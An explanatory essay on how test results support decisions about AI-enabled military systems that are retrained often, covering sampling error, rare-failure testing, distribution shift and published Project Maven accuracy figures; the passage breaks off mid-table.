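# Using Test Results to Make Decisions About AI-Enabled Systems That Keep Changing

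## Tests, configurations and the decisions they support

Test and evaluation is the work of finding out what a system can do before people depend on it. The two words name separate jobs. Testers run a system, or a part of it, and record what happens. Evaluators judge from those records what the system can do, where it fails and what risk its users would be taking. The definition in the US Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DT&E)* joins both: the "deliberate exercising" of real or virtual systems, and an evaluation of the responses that yields information on capabilities and limitations. (The Department of War, or the Pentagon for short, went by the name Department of Defense until late 2025, and most of its documents on AI testing carry the older name.)

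A test covers particular cases, and an evaluation has to draw conclusions about other cases from the results. This is the hard part of evaluating an AI-enabled system, which has at least one component that developers produced by machine learning. They fitted an adjustable mathematical function, the model, to a large number of examples instead of writing out a procedure. The test cases are few compared with the situations the system will meet, and the developers often keep changing the model after the test.

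The running example is an invented detector. An army requires software that finds at least 90% of the vehicles in aerial images. The developer retrains the detector every month. Version A finds 930 of the 1,000 vehicles (93%) in a withheld test set, meaning test data that the developer never sees. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational tests of AI, calls this the independent test dataset and keeps it separate from the ordinary test set, which developers and testers share.

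Those testers tested a configuration, which is everything that can change the system's behaviour. The detector's configuration consists of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the confidence threshold above which it reports a vehicle, any compression used to fit the model on the aircraft's computer, the camera, the computer itself, and the procedure an operator uses to check the reports. In a system built around a language model, the configuration also includes the prompt. A version is one fixed configuration, and an update replaces one version with another. Lowering the threshold therefore creates a new version, even if the weights stay the same.

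The Department of Defense manual requires testers to consider what happens when someone compresses a model or converts it for a different platform. A programme's test strategy must name the measures that will need re-evaluation as new sensors and data feeds arrive. Test plans must also make clear whether models train during test events, since training changes the model being tested.

### Two kinds of testing, two kinds of decision

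American defence programmes divide testing by purpose. Contractors and the government both carry out developmental testing, which guides engineers while they build a system. The government carries out operational testing to check whether typical users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, places developmental testing before initial production or deployment and operational testing before full-rate production or deployment. Different Pentagon offices oversee the two. The Department of Defense manual extends operational testing of AI-enabled systems into their years of service.

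Test results inform two kinds of decision. Engineering decisions shape the system, for example by retraining the model, moving the threshold or choosing a smaller design that needs less cooling. Acquisition decisions commit an organisation to buying the system, fielding it (putting it into real use) or keeping it in service. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the two kinds under separate headings. Its engineering questions include whether the available data are sufficient to train a model for the mission and whether the platform has enough electrical power to run it. Its acquisition decisions include the comparison of rival solutions before a programme starts, the milestone reviews that decide whether a programme enters its next phase, and the review of whether a system is ready for operational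 test.

The engineer and the buyer use the same result, 930 out of 1,000, differently. An engineer choosing between two candidate models mostly needs to know which is better. If both models ran on the same images, many flaws in the test set will have affected both about equally, and a wrong choice may last no more than a month, until the next retraining. The buyer needs to know whether the success rate will be at least 90% in the places where the aircraft will fly, for as long as the system stays in service. Flaws in the test set do not cancel out in this case, and a mistake can take years to undo.

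Pentagon programmes draw up a table called the Integrated Decision Support Key, which lists the major decisions and the test data that each one requires. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends marking every test in that table as a one-time event, a repeated event or a near-continuous assessment. This change has large consequences for the budget because conventional schedules assume that each piece of work happens only once.

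### Why results from a conventional weapon carried further

The US Air Force set up its Test Center in 1951, partly to reduce the rate of aircraft mishaps, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Its testers never flew every combination of height, speed, load and weather, but they could still infer a good deal about the combinations they had skipped.

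One reason is that the design did not change, so the guns used in tests and those sent to the field were built from the same drawings. Before a major weapon leaves its engineering phase, the programme has to show that the design is stable and meets the requirements in test, and that manufacturing processes are under control. GAO notes that initial operational tests have traditionally used units from the first, low-rate production run.

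Testers can use physics to predict how a conventional system will perform in conditions they did not test. Such a system has a performance envelope, the range of conditions within which it works as required, and engineers can usually state it in a few limits. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the examples of an aircraft (a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds, permissible weather) and an artillery piece (minimum and maximum range, precision, rate of fire). Inside the envelope, behaviour changes smoothly and rather slowly. Suppose a gun misses by 60 metres on average at a range of 15 kilometres and by 80 metres at 20. Testers can interpolate to expect a miss of about 70 metres at 17.5 kilometres without firing the gun at that range. With a sound physical model, they can also extrapolate some way past the longest shot they fired.

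Testers know where performance stops changing smoothly. The behavior of aircraft and shells changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice conversation gets sharply worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. A test team can run extra tests around those points and rely on the curve elsewhere.

Real programmes fit this description only loosely, since weapons received upgrades and ordinary software can fail on a single odd input. The guidebook nonetheless treats hand-written programs, including older rule-based AI, as "just software". People can read the logic of such programs, and standard software tests apply to them. In the guidebook's account, the new difficulties begin with machine learning.

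### What a learned model does to the inference

The Department of Defense guidebook lists five properties of AI models that make it unsafe to generalise from particular tests:

- Outputs are unpredictable in practice. Errors follow no known statistical distribution, so a long record of small errors gives little warning of a large one.
- Small changes in the input can change the output sharply. Two photographs of one truck, taken a second apart, may get different answers. A tester who wants to repeat a failure may not manage it, because nobody can recreate the input exactly.
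- Some models are so complex and opaque that even their developers cannot read their behaviour off the inside. In most cases no theory predicts where the model's equivalent of the speed of sound lies.
- The parameter spaces have very many dimensions. An image model may have hundreds of millions of learned coefficients. The guidebook also uses "parameter space" for the conditions a system meets, and there the combinations multiply fast: ten conditions with five settings each make nearly ten million.
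- Outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways. Extra images of desert roads might alter what the detector does over forest.

Most of these difficulties would affect testing even if the model never changed again. The guidebook also lists the normally rapid pace of configuration changes, which means the tested configuration may already have been replaced when the evaluation arrives.

A conventional system has problems near the limits of its operating envelope, but a learned model may also fail in scattered patches well inside them, so good results at two altitudes do not rule out failures between them. The department concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Comprehensive testing meant describing the envelope without trying every case, interpolating between test points and extrapolating beyond them. The department thinks testers can no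 longer justify these steps for such components.

The guidebook's wording suggests more certainty about how much they have lost than its evidence supports. An undated web page from the same office, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, is milder: comprehensive testing "has become challenging", and traditional test design "may be insufficient". The milder wording is easier to defend, because the guidebook offers consensus guidance and reports no experiment of its own on how much each property weakens a prediction. The guidebook also allows that conventional experimental designs might still capture a system's average performance, and its warning is about the worst case. The invented army's requirement is an average, 90% of vehicles, so its testers are in a better position than a team that must show that a weapon will never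 mistake an ambulance for a tank.

Both texts also call fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". That is true of a system that keeps learning while in use. If a system changes only when its developer releases an update, a programme can choose to freeze a version, test it and field exactly that version, although the model will become outdated. The detector has a fixed configuration between releases, but not for long. GAO found that 79 major defence programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. A model updated monthly would go through about 144 versions in that time.

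The department therefore concludes that an evaluation must now hold beyond the conditions of the test "and even beyond the tested version(s) of the ML model". Tests alone cannot support that, so the guidebook calls for a wider set of evidence, which may include mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour and records of how the developers built it.

### The rules in force

The guidebook is advisory. According to GAO, Pentagon policies require courses of action, while guidance on testing is generally optional. When the developmental-test office wrote its Department of Defense web page, it had no formally approved policy on AI and referred readers to the guidebook in the meantime.

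Operational testing does have a binding document, the Department of Defense manual that took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems in all of the department's acquisition pathways. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model such as the vehicle detector learns from examples labelled with the right answer, because the department considers test procedures most mature there. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", and the department promises an update when test procedures for them mature.

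The manual requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, a failing of systems that generate content, but it contains no operational test procedure for language models. The guidebook discusses generative AI briefly and leaves the emerging test issues to future releases.

The official listings for the first part of 2026 show no revision to either document. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, with entries as late as 10 July 2026, gives the manual its original date and no change number. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry dates from 8 April 2026, dates the guidebook 27 February 2025 and lists no successor. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a public briefing on the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited listeners to take part in a second version. The Department of Defense has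 covered autonomy separately since September 2025, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

As of March 2026, according to GAO, the Pentagon planned to revise its general policies on weapon testing by the end of the year. The revisions may not require more testing. In November 2025 the secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, whereas the guidebook says AI is expected to need additional rounds of test and evaluation, with higher costs and longer schedules.

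### From 930 vehicles to a decision

Anyone who uses version A's count to justify fielding the detector has to infer from it how the detector will perform on untested cases, as part of the whole system, and in later versions.

Untested cases raise two separate problems. First, the 1,000 vehicles are a sample, and another 1,000 of the same kind would give a somewhat different count. Second, the system may also encounter vehicles of other kinds, such as those under snow or camouflage nets, or in a city when the test images showed farmland. A larger sample of the original kind reduces random variation but does not show how the system performs on these other kinds.

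A fielded model is also always part of a larger system. Version A scored 93% on stored images. In service, a camera takes the picture, a compressed copy of the model runs on the aircraft's computer, and a busy operator decides whether to believe the report. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose advice the Department of Defense guidebook summarises, expects a model to behave quite differently in real operations than in a laboratory test. Partly for that reason, the manual focuses operational tests on the model as integrated with the rest of the system.

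The test report describes version A. If the buyer takes three months to read it, approve the purchase and accept delivery, version D will be running by then. Retraining can make a model worse as well as better, and the manual warns test planners that even the same training data can produce different models on different runs. Version D might find 950 of the 1,000 vehicles, or 890. It might also find 930 again but miss a different 70, which would matter a lot to operators who had learned where version A was weak.

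Evidence for one of these inferences does not make up for missing evidence for another. A buyer who spends the whole test budget on testing version A with 10,000 more stored images will know very precisely how it performs on stored images, but those tests will not show how it performs in other conditions or how other versions perform.

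## What a finite test shows about one fixed version

Even if the developer stopped retraining the detector, and every vehicle it encountered in service came from the same mix as the test images, version A's success rate would still be uncertain, because 1,000 vehicles are only a sample from that mix. A sample of this size provides fairly good evidence about an average such as the army's 90%, much less about rare failures, and almost none about very rare ones.

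### The margin around 93%

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide for people who test language models, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The test score then estimates the score over that whole population. The same reasoning applies to a vehicle detector. If it finds a share p of n independent vehicles, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.93 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points.

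A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 91.4% to 94.6%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for shares close to 0 or 100%, gives 91.2% to 94.4%. The "95%" means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh samples of 1,000 vehicles and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate. The whole interval lies above 90%, so Version A meets the requirement on this calculation. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many vehicles.

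*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the detector always gives the same answer to the same image, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 93%, with no margin of error. The interval describes the uncertainty in its generalized accuracy, which is what the army is paying for. The interval also assumes that nobody has already used the test set to choose between models.

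### Vehicles that come in groups

The formula assumes that each vehicle is an independent trial. But aerial images often show vehicles close together, in convoys or car parks, and haze that hides one truck probably hides the truck next to it.

Say the 1,000 vehicles come ten to an image, and the results for two vehicles in the same image have a correlation of 0.2. (At 0, missing one vehicle tells you nothing about the next. At 1, the detector finds all ten or none.) For groups of m vehicles with correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

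1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 1,000 vehicles therefore provide only about as much information as 357 independent ones. The standard error rises to 1.35 points, and the lower limit from the simple formula falls to about 90.4%. Wilson's formula gives a lower limit of 89.9% for 357 vehicles. A sensible evaluator would ask for more data, because whether version A meets the threshold now depends on which of these standard formulas is used.

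Adding new images increases the effective sample more than adding vehicles to the same images. Doubling the number of vehicles in the same 100 images would raise the effective sample only to about 417, while adding another 100 images with ten vehicles each would raise it to about 714.

The 0.2 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Miller measured the effect on real language-model tests. One of them, MGSM, consists of 250 mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as 1,000 independent questions would have been. In a third test, RACE-H, it raised the standard error by only 10%. Testers cannot guess the correction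 from the layout of the test, so they have to calculate it from the results, which they can do only if they recorded which cases belong together.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

Now give the army a second requirement: the detector may report an ambulance as a military vehicle less than once in 1,000 times. The simplest test plan allows no failures. If R is the chance that a single trial succeeds, then n independent trials all succeed with probability Rⁿ. A detector exactly at the limit has R = 0.999. The testers want so many trials that such a detector would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

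0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), which is 2,995 trials.

A handy approximation is three divided by the failure rate.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the resulting "95% confidence" means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit. To state that probability, an assessor needs a defensible belief about the system from before the test. A strong prior belief can also reduce the number of trials needed.

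The zero-failure plan is hard on good systems. A detector that fails once in 10,000 times, ten times better than the army demands, would still fail at least once in 2,995 trials about 26% of the time. Testers can tolerate a failure or two if they run more trials:

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
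| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Testers have to choose the column before they start. If a team plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,740 trials hoping for no more, a detector whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit can pass in two ways: with no failures in 2,995 trials, or with one in 4,740. Its overall chance of passing is then about 7.6% instead of 5%.

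Grouping weakens the evidence here too. Software failures often come in runs, because the inputs that cause them are similar and a system may receive several in a row. For the detector, that could be a series of frames showing the same ambulance from nearly the same angle. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with one extra number, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If that probability is one half, failures come in runs of two on average. In their model, a detector with a failure rate at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would then pass all 2,995 trials about 22% of the time, and the testers would need nearly 6,000 trials to bring that back down to 5%.

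Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming trials are independent can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic". In some scenarios in their 2022 paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a system that never failed earns less confidence than one that failed a few times. This is because an assessor who doubts that the trials were independent must allow that a long run without failures may have been the same easy test repeated many times.

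### Failures too rare to test for

Running three thousand trials is manageable, but the number needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, and the worst failures have to be the rarest.

The same problem arose in aviation long before it arose in machine learning. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this failure rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

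In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a requirement of this order. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a decent estimate.

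Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by starting with a failure-free record and calculating the chance that it continues. If an observer knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing, then under their assumptions the probability that it runs another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The system therefore has an even chance of lasting another t hours, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a further million is about one in a thousand.

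Testers can repair each failure as it turns up, but each repair creates a new version, and the returns diminish. Testers find the frequent faults early, and the faults that remain are ones they rarely encounter. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

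Butler and Finelli did find one case where this much testing is practical. If a system receives only one input a month in service, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they can compress the ten billion hours into 16 days. A flight-control computer takes ten inputs a second in service, so testing it this way saves no time. The detector falls somewhere in between, since a computer can process stored images much faster than an aircraft can collect them, but its testers run out of images before they run out of time. To show that it misreads fewer than one ambulance in a million, they would need three million independent pictures of ambulances, each with a correct label.

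*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made the same arithmetic famous outside aviation by applying it to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Average human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

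Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the first distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the company's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver. This does not overturn Kalra and Paddock's argument, because they asked what a developer could show before releasing the cars, and a robotaxi fleet collects its miles after release. Their formula also applies only to an unchanging car in unchanging conditions, but Zhao and colleagues note that developers typically update their vehicles while the miles add up.

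Driving is a good way to measure how often common events happen. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study found that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 robotaxi crashes, enough to estimate their crash rate to within about 25% either way, and the difference from human drivers is much larger than that.

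Whether testing is feasible therefore depends on the limit set in the requirement. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli do not contradict this. A buyer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 should insist on the trials, but a buyer with a limit of 1 in a billion should ask what other evidence there is, since no feasible test can show that the system meets that limit.

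### One version, different answers

The detector always gives the same answer for the same image, but many systems can give different answers to the same input. A language model usually picks each next word at random, favoring the more likely words, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. The same prompt can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, with no change of version. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for such tests, warns that the scores from two runs of a single model can be further apart than the published scores of two rival models.

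A score from such a system therefore varies for two reasons. The testers might have drawn easier or harder questions, and the model might have been luckier or unluckier on the questions they drew. One run cannot separate the two, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model always gets that question wrong or only sometimes. Repeated runs can. If the testers put each of n questions to the model K times and average the results, the variance of the overall score is

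(variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n.

Repeating questions shrinks only the second term, the variance within a question. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly over the questions, from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A common mistake is to ask 1,000 questions five times each and report 5,000 trials. The five answers to one question are not independent, just as the ten vehicles in one image are not.

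Setting the temperature to zero removes random variation between runs, but in Miller's example it does not reduce the total variance. The model now always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at the old setting, but repeating the test can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. In a second example, it rises from 67% to 75%. Temperature is part of the configuration, so a score at zero describes a different version from the one that will run at the normal setting.

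Separating the two kinds of variation can also help an engineer decide how to improve a score. NIST compared two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table problems than on the logic problems, and their failures were more concentrated in particular questions. Asking several times and taking the majority answer might therefore improve the logic score. It would help less on the table problems, because the majority answer will still be wrong on questions that a model reliably gets wrong.

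### The average and the worst case

All of these calculations concern rates averaged over the mix of cases. A random sample is the right way to estimate such rates because it includes each kind of case about as often as that kind occurs, but this also makes it a poor way to find the worst case.

Suppose that version A misses every vehicle parked under a striped awning, and that one vehicle in 10,000 is parked that way. A random sample of 1,000 vehicles has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If one does turn up, it adds a single miss to the other 70, and nobody investigates it. The awnings lower the average detection rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, so the 93% is still a good estimate of that average. But a commander can't use it to predict how version A will perform against an opponent who parks many vehicles under striped awnings.

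Littlewood and Strigini explain that software failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than too much of some identifiable stress, so testers can't find the worst case by overloading the software, as engineers do with a bridge. This applies even more to a learned model, which may fail on scattered groups of inputs well inside its normal range.

The alternative is adversarial search, in which testers or a program deliberately look for failures. They make small changes to an image, such as altering the shadows, turning the vehicle, or adding a patch of paint. They keep whichever change lowers the detector's confidence and repeat the process until it gets the image wrong. This kind of search might find the awnings in an afternoon. One such failure refutes a claim that the detector never makes a particular mistake, and it gives the engineers something specific to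 fix.

The search cannot show how often the detector fails in use. If it produces 40 failures in 500 attempts, the 8% reflects the searchers' skill as much as the detector's quality, and a better team might have found 200. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar judgement about stress tests of ordinary software, which they considered much more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability. Testers can deliberately oversample hard cases and still estimate a failure rate by reweighting the results, provided they know how much more often they picked each kind of case than it occurs in use. They don't know this when they choose new attempts based on which earlier ones made the detector fail, so the search's 40 failures should stay out of the tally with the 930 and the 70.

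An unsuccessful search for failures is also weak evidence. It shows that these searchers found nothing with this method in this much time. The better they were at finding failures elsewhere, the more reassuring that result is.

Ruling out a failure altogether requires a proof that it cannot happen. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends mathematical proofs alongside physical tests, and such proofs can cover every input at once. But as Littlewood and Strigini observed, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For the detector, someone would first have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show an ambulance.

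## From the conditions tested to the conditions of use

Version A's 93% success rate is an average over one mix of images, in which 800 of the 1,000 vehicles stood in desert. The army may use the detector in places with more vegetation. The detector's conditions of use are the situations it will encounter in the field and how often it will encounter each. When these conditions differ from those in the test or training data, engineers call the difference distribution shift. It can lower the success rate even if nobody changes the detector.

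### Reweighting a test result

Testers can allow for a different mix if they recorded the conditions of every test case. Version A found 768 of the 800 desert vehicles (96%) and 162 of the 200 forest vehicles (81%). To project these results onto a new mix, testers multiply the success rate in each condition by that condition's share in use, and add up the products:

expected success rate = Σ (share in use × success rate in that condition)

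With the test's shares, the sum is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 81% = 93%, the original result. In a region where 30% of the vehicles are in desert and 70% in forest, it is 0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 81% = 85.5%, and the same detector no longer meets the army's requirement of 90%. It meets the requirement as long as no more than 40% of the vehicles are in forest. A buyer who knows where the aircraft will fly can use that limit without knowing anything about machine learning.

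The projection is less precise than the original score because forest now carries 70% of the weight, but the forest rate comes from only 200 vehicles. If every vehicle counts as an independent trial, the standard error rises from 0.8 to almost 2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 81.7% to 89.3%. If testers had known the mix in advance, they could have collected 300 desert vehicles and 700 forest ones, which would have given a standard error of 1.1 points with the same total number of vehicles.

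Two competent testers can disagree about the same software because they tested it on different mixes of inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, gives the example of a supplier who promises that a program will tell cats from dogs 90% of the time. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94%, and one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%, so one passes the program and the other fails it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and both testers would have reached 90.7% if they had weighted their results by that ratio.

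It is hard to know what share of use will fall under each condition. Wiesbrock proposes describing the conditions of use with a probability model. For an automatic train, an engineer lists what can occur along the line and how often each thing occurs on its own, then adds rules for how these depend on one another (it is warmer in summer than in winter). An algorithm works out a consistent probability for every combination, and testers draw their cases in those proportions. This looks workable for a railway, whose operator can count how often each condition occurs. But an army's opponent chooses some of the conditions the army faces, and an opponent who learns that version A performs poorly in forest will park there. A military buyer should therefore look at the lowest rate in any single condition as well as the weighted average. For version A the lowest rate is 81%, and the expected rate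 cannot fall below that under any mix of desert and forest.

That floor holds only if the success rate within each condition stays the same, as the method assumes. Suppose 150 of the 200 forest vehicles were in clearings, where version A found 135 (90%), and 50 were under trees, where it found 27 (54%). If half of the forest vehicles in the new region are under trees, the forest rate drops to 72% and the overall rate to 79.2%. Testers can correct the projection by treating clearings and tree cover as separate conditions, but the rate under trees is then estimated from only 50 vehicles and has a standard error of 7 points. Splitting the conditions further makes the assumption more believable but leaves less data for estimating each rate.

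### Conditions that nobody tested

Adjusting the shares cannot account for snow. The test set contains no vehicles in snow, so testers have no success rate to multiply by snow's share. If they rescale the desert and forest shares to total 100%, they assume that version A does as well in snow as it does on average in those two conditions.

They can at least work out how much the gap matters. Suppose 70% of the vehicles in use are in desert, 10% in forest and 20% in snow. The tested conditions, desert and forest, contribute 75.3 percentage points to the overall rate. Snow adds between 0 and 20 points, so the overall rate lies between 75.3% and 95.3%. To reach 90%, version A would have to find at least 73.5% of the vehicles in snow, and a modest winter trial could probably show whether it does. If snow made up only 1% of use, the army could skip the trial, at least for the purpose of estimating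 the average.

A programme that cannot wait until winter to collect pictures of snow might add synthetic snow to existing pictures. The Department of Defense manual allows synthetic data in the independent test dataset. The department's guidebook warns that a model trained on synthetic data will work in the real world only if those data share the relevant correlations with real data, and that nobody usually knows in advance which correlations matter. The same doubt applies to tests that use synthetic data. The guidebook suggests comparing synthetic and real data with principal components analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of data varies. This comparison can reveal signs that the synthetic data are unrealistic, but it cannot prove that a model will treat synthetic snow like real snow.

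Project Maven encountered real snow. The Pentagon started the programme in 2017 to find objects in drone video using machine learning, and its first data came from the Middle East, Afghanistan and Somalia. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a software platform that draws on many data feeds, which CSIS distinguishes from Maven's target-recognition models in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026). The accuracy figures are for object recognition and became public through journalists. A Military Times report by Katie Livingstone, carried by Air Force Times (2026), repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The reporter Katrina Manson gave other figures in a 2026 interview with The Wire China about her book on the project, and *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of that book, gives a few more.

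| Conditions | Published accuracy | Where |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | about 60% (human analysts: 84%) | Air Force Times |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | below 30% | Air Force Times |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |

The pattern is plain, but the figures are rough. They come from different models in different years, without the number of cases or a definition of a correct answer. The 60% is a weighted average, and without its weights, a commander who expects clear weather can't tell how accurate the models would be. If the models scored 30% in adverse conditions and those made up a quarter of the cases, they must have scored 70% in the rest. If adverse conditions made up half of the cases, that figure rises to 90%.

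Manson attributes the results in the Philippines to different objects and a largely green background. In Ukraine, the models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell working tanks from ones with their turrets blown off. Developers collected new satellite images and retrained the models, and the scores began to recover, but this took time that an army may not have in the first days of a war. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the system was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine.

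These numbers are out of date because developers have retrained the models repeatedly. Newer official statements are mostly about other things, and none of the sources below gives a buyer a success rate to reweight. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, as saying that one targeting cell had cut its timeline from hours to minutes in an exercise. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that the agency had drawn up formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them Maven's. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the agency, calls the technology mature but also wants developers to validate models for targeting "across sensors, conditions, and time".

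The less official accounts from 2026 suggest that performance still depends heavily on conditions. Manson told The Wire China that a model for recognising Chinese warships had become good enough to show to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, yet its accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". A splash of seawater on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged, although he thought it effective against targets in the open.

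### Interpolating between test points

Terrain can be sorted into categories such as desert and forest, but altitude, haze and the height of the sun vary continuously, so testers cannot try every value. The traditional answer is a designed experiment, in which testers pick a few settings of each condition, run the system at chosen combinations, and fit a statistical model that predicts performance in between. With two altitudes, two sun heights and two levels of haze, eight combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each condition and to check whether one changes the effect of another.

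Predicting performance between tested conditions depends on the response being smooth. Suppose version A finds 96% of vehicles from an altitude of 1,000 metres and 88% from 3,000 metres, each with a standard error of 1 point. A straight line between them predicts 92% at 2,000 metres, with a standard error of only 0.7 points because the prediction averages two independent measurements. The testers would report more certainty about this untested altitude than about either altitude they tested. That can be reasonable for a shell in flight, where physics supports using a straight line. But if vehicles seen from 2,000 metres have a size in pixels that was rare in the detector's training images, the true rate might be 70%, and the measurements at the other two altitudes would not reveal the drop.

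According to the Department of Defense guidebook, this is why designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable machine-learning systems are and to miss their worst behaviour. The methods assume that the response is continuous and that the spread of results at the tested points limits the error between them. Learned models do not reliably satisfy either assumption. Adding a test at 2,000 metres would catch this dip but not one at 1,500.

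The guidebook objects to interpolating between tested altitudes. Testers who only need average performance can avoid interpolating by testing at a random sample of all the altitudes the aircraft will use. They give up the neat curve of performance against altitude, and they still need adversarial search to find the worst case.

### Which combinations the data contain

Another approach checks which combinations of conditions the data contain, without predicting performance. It comes from testing ordinary software, where a fault may appear only when two or three settings coincide. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to compare the datasets behind a learned model.

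*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures. The t-way coverage of a dataset is the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in it. Set-difference coverage is the proportion of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another, so 0 means none are missing and 1 means all are.

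Take three conditions for the detector, each with two values. There are eight kinds of image:

| Terrain | Light | Camera angle | Training data | Test data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
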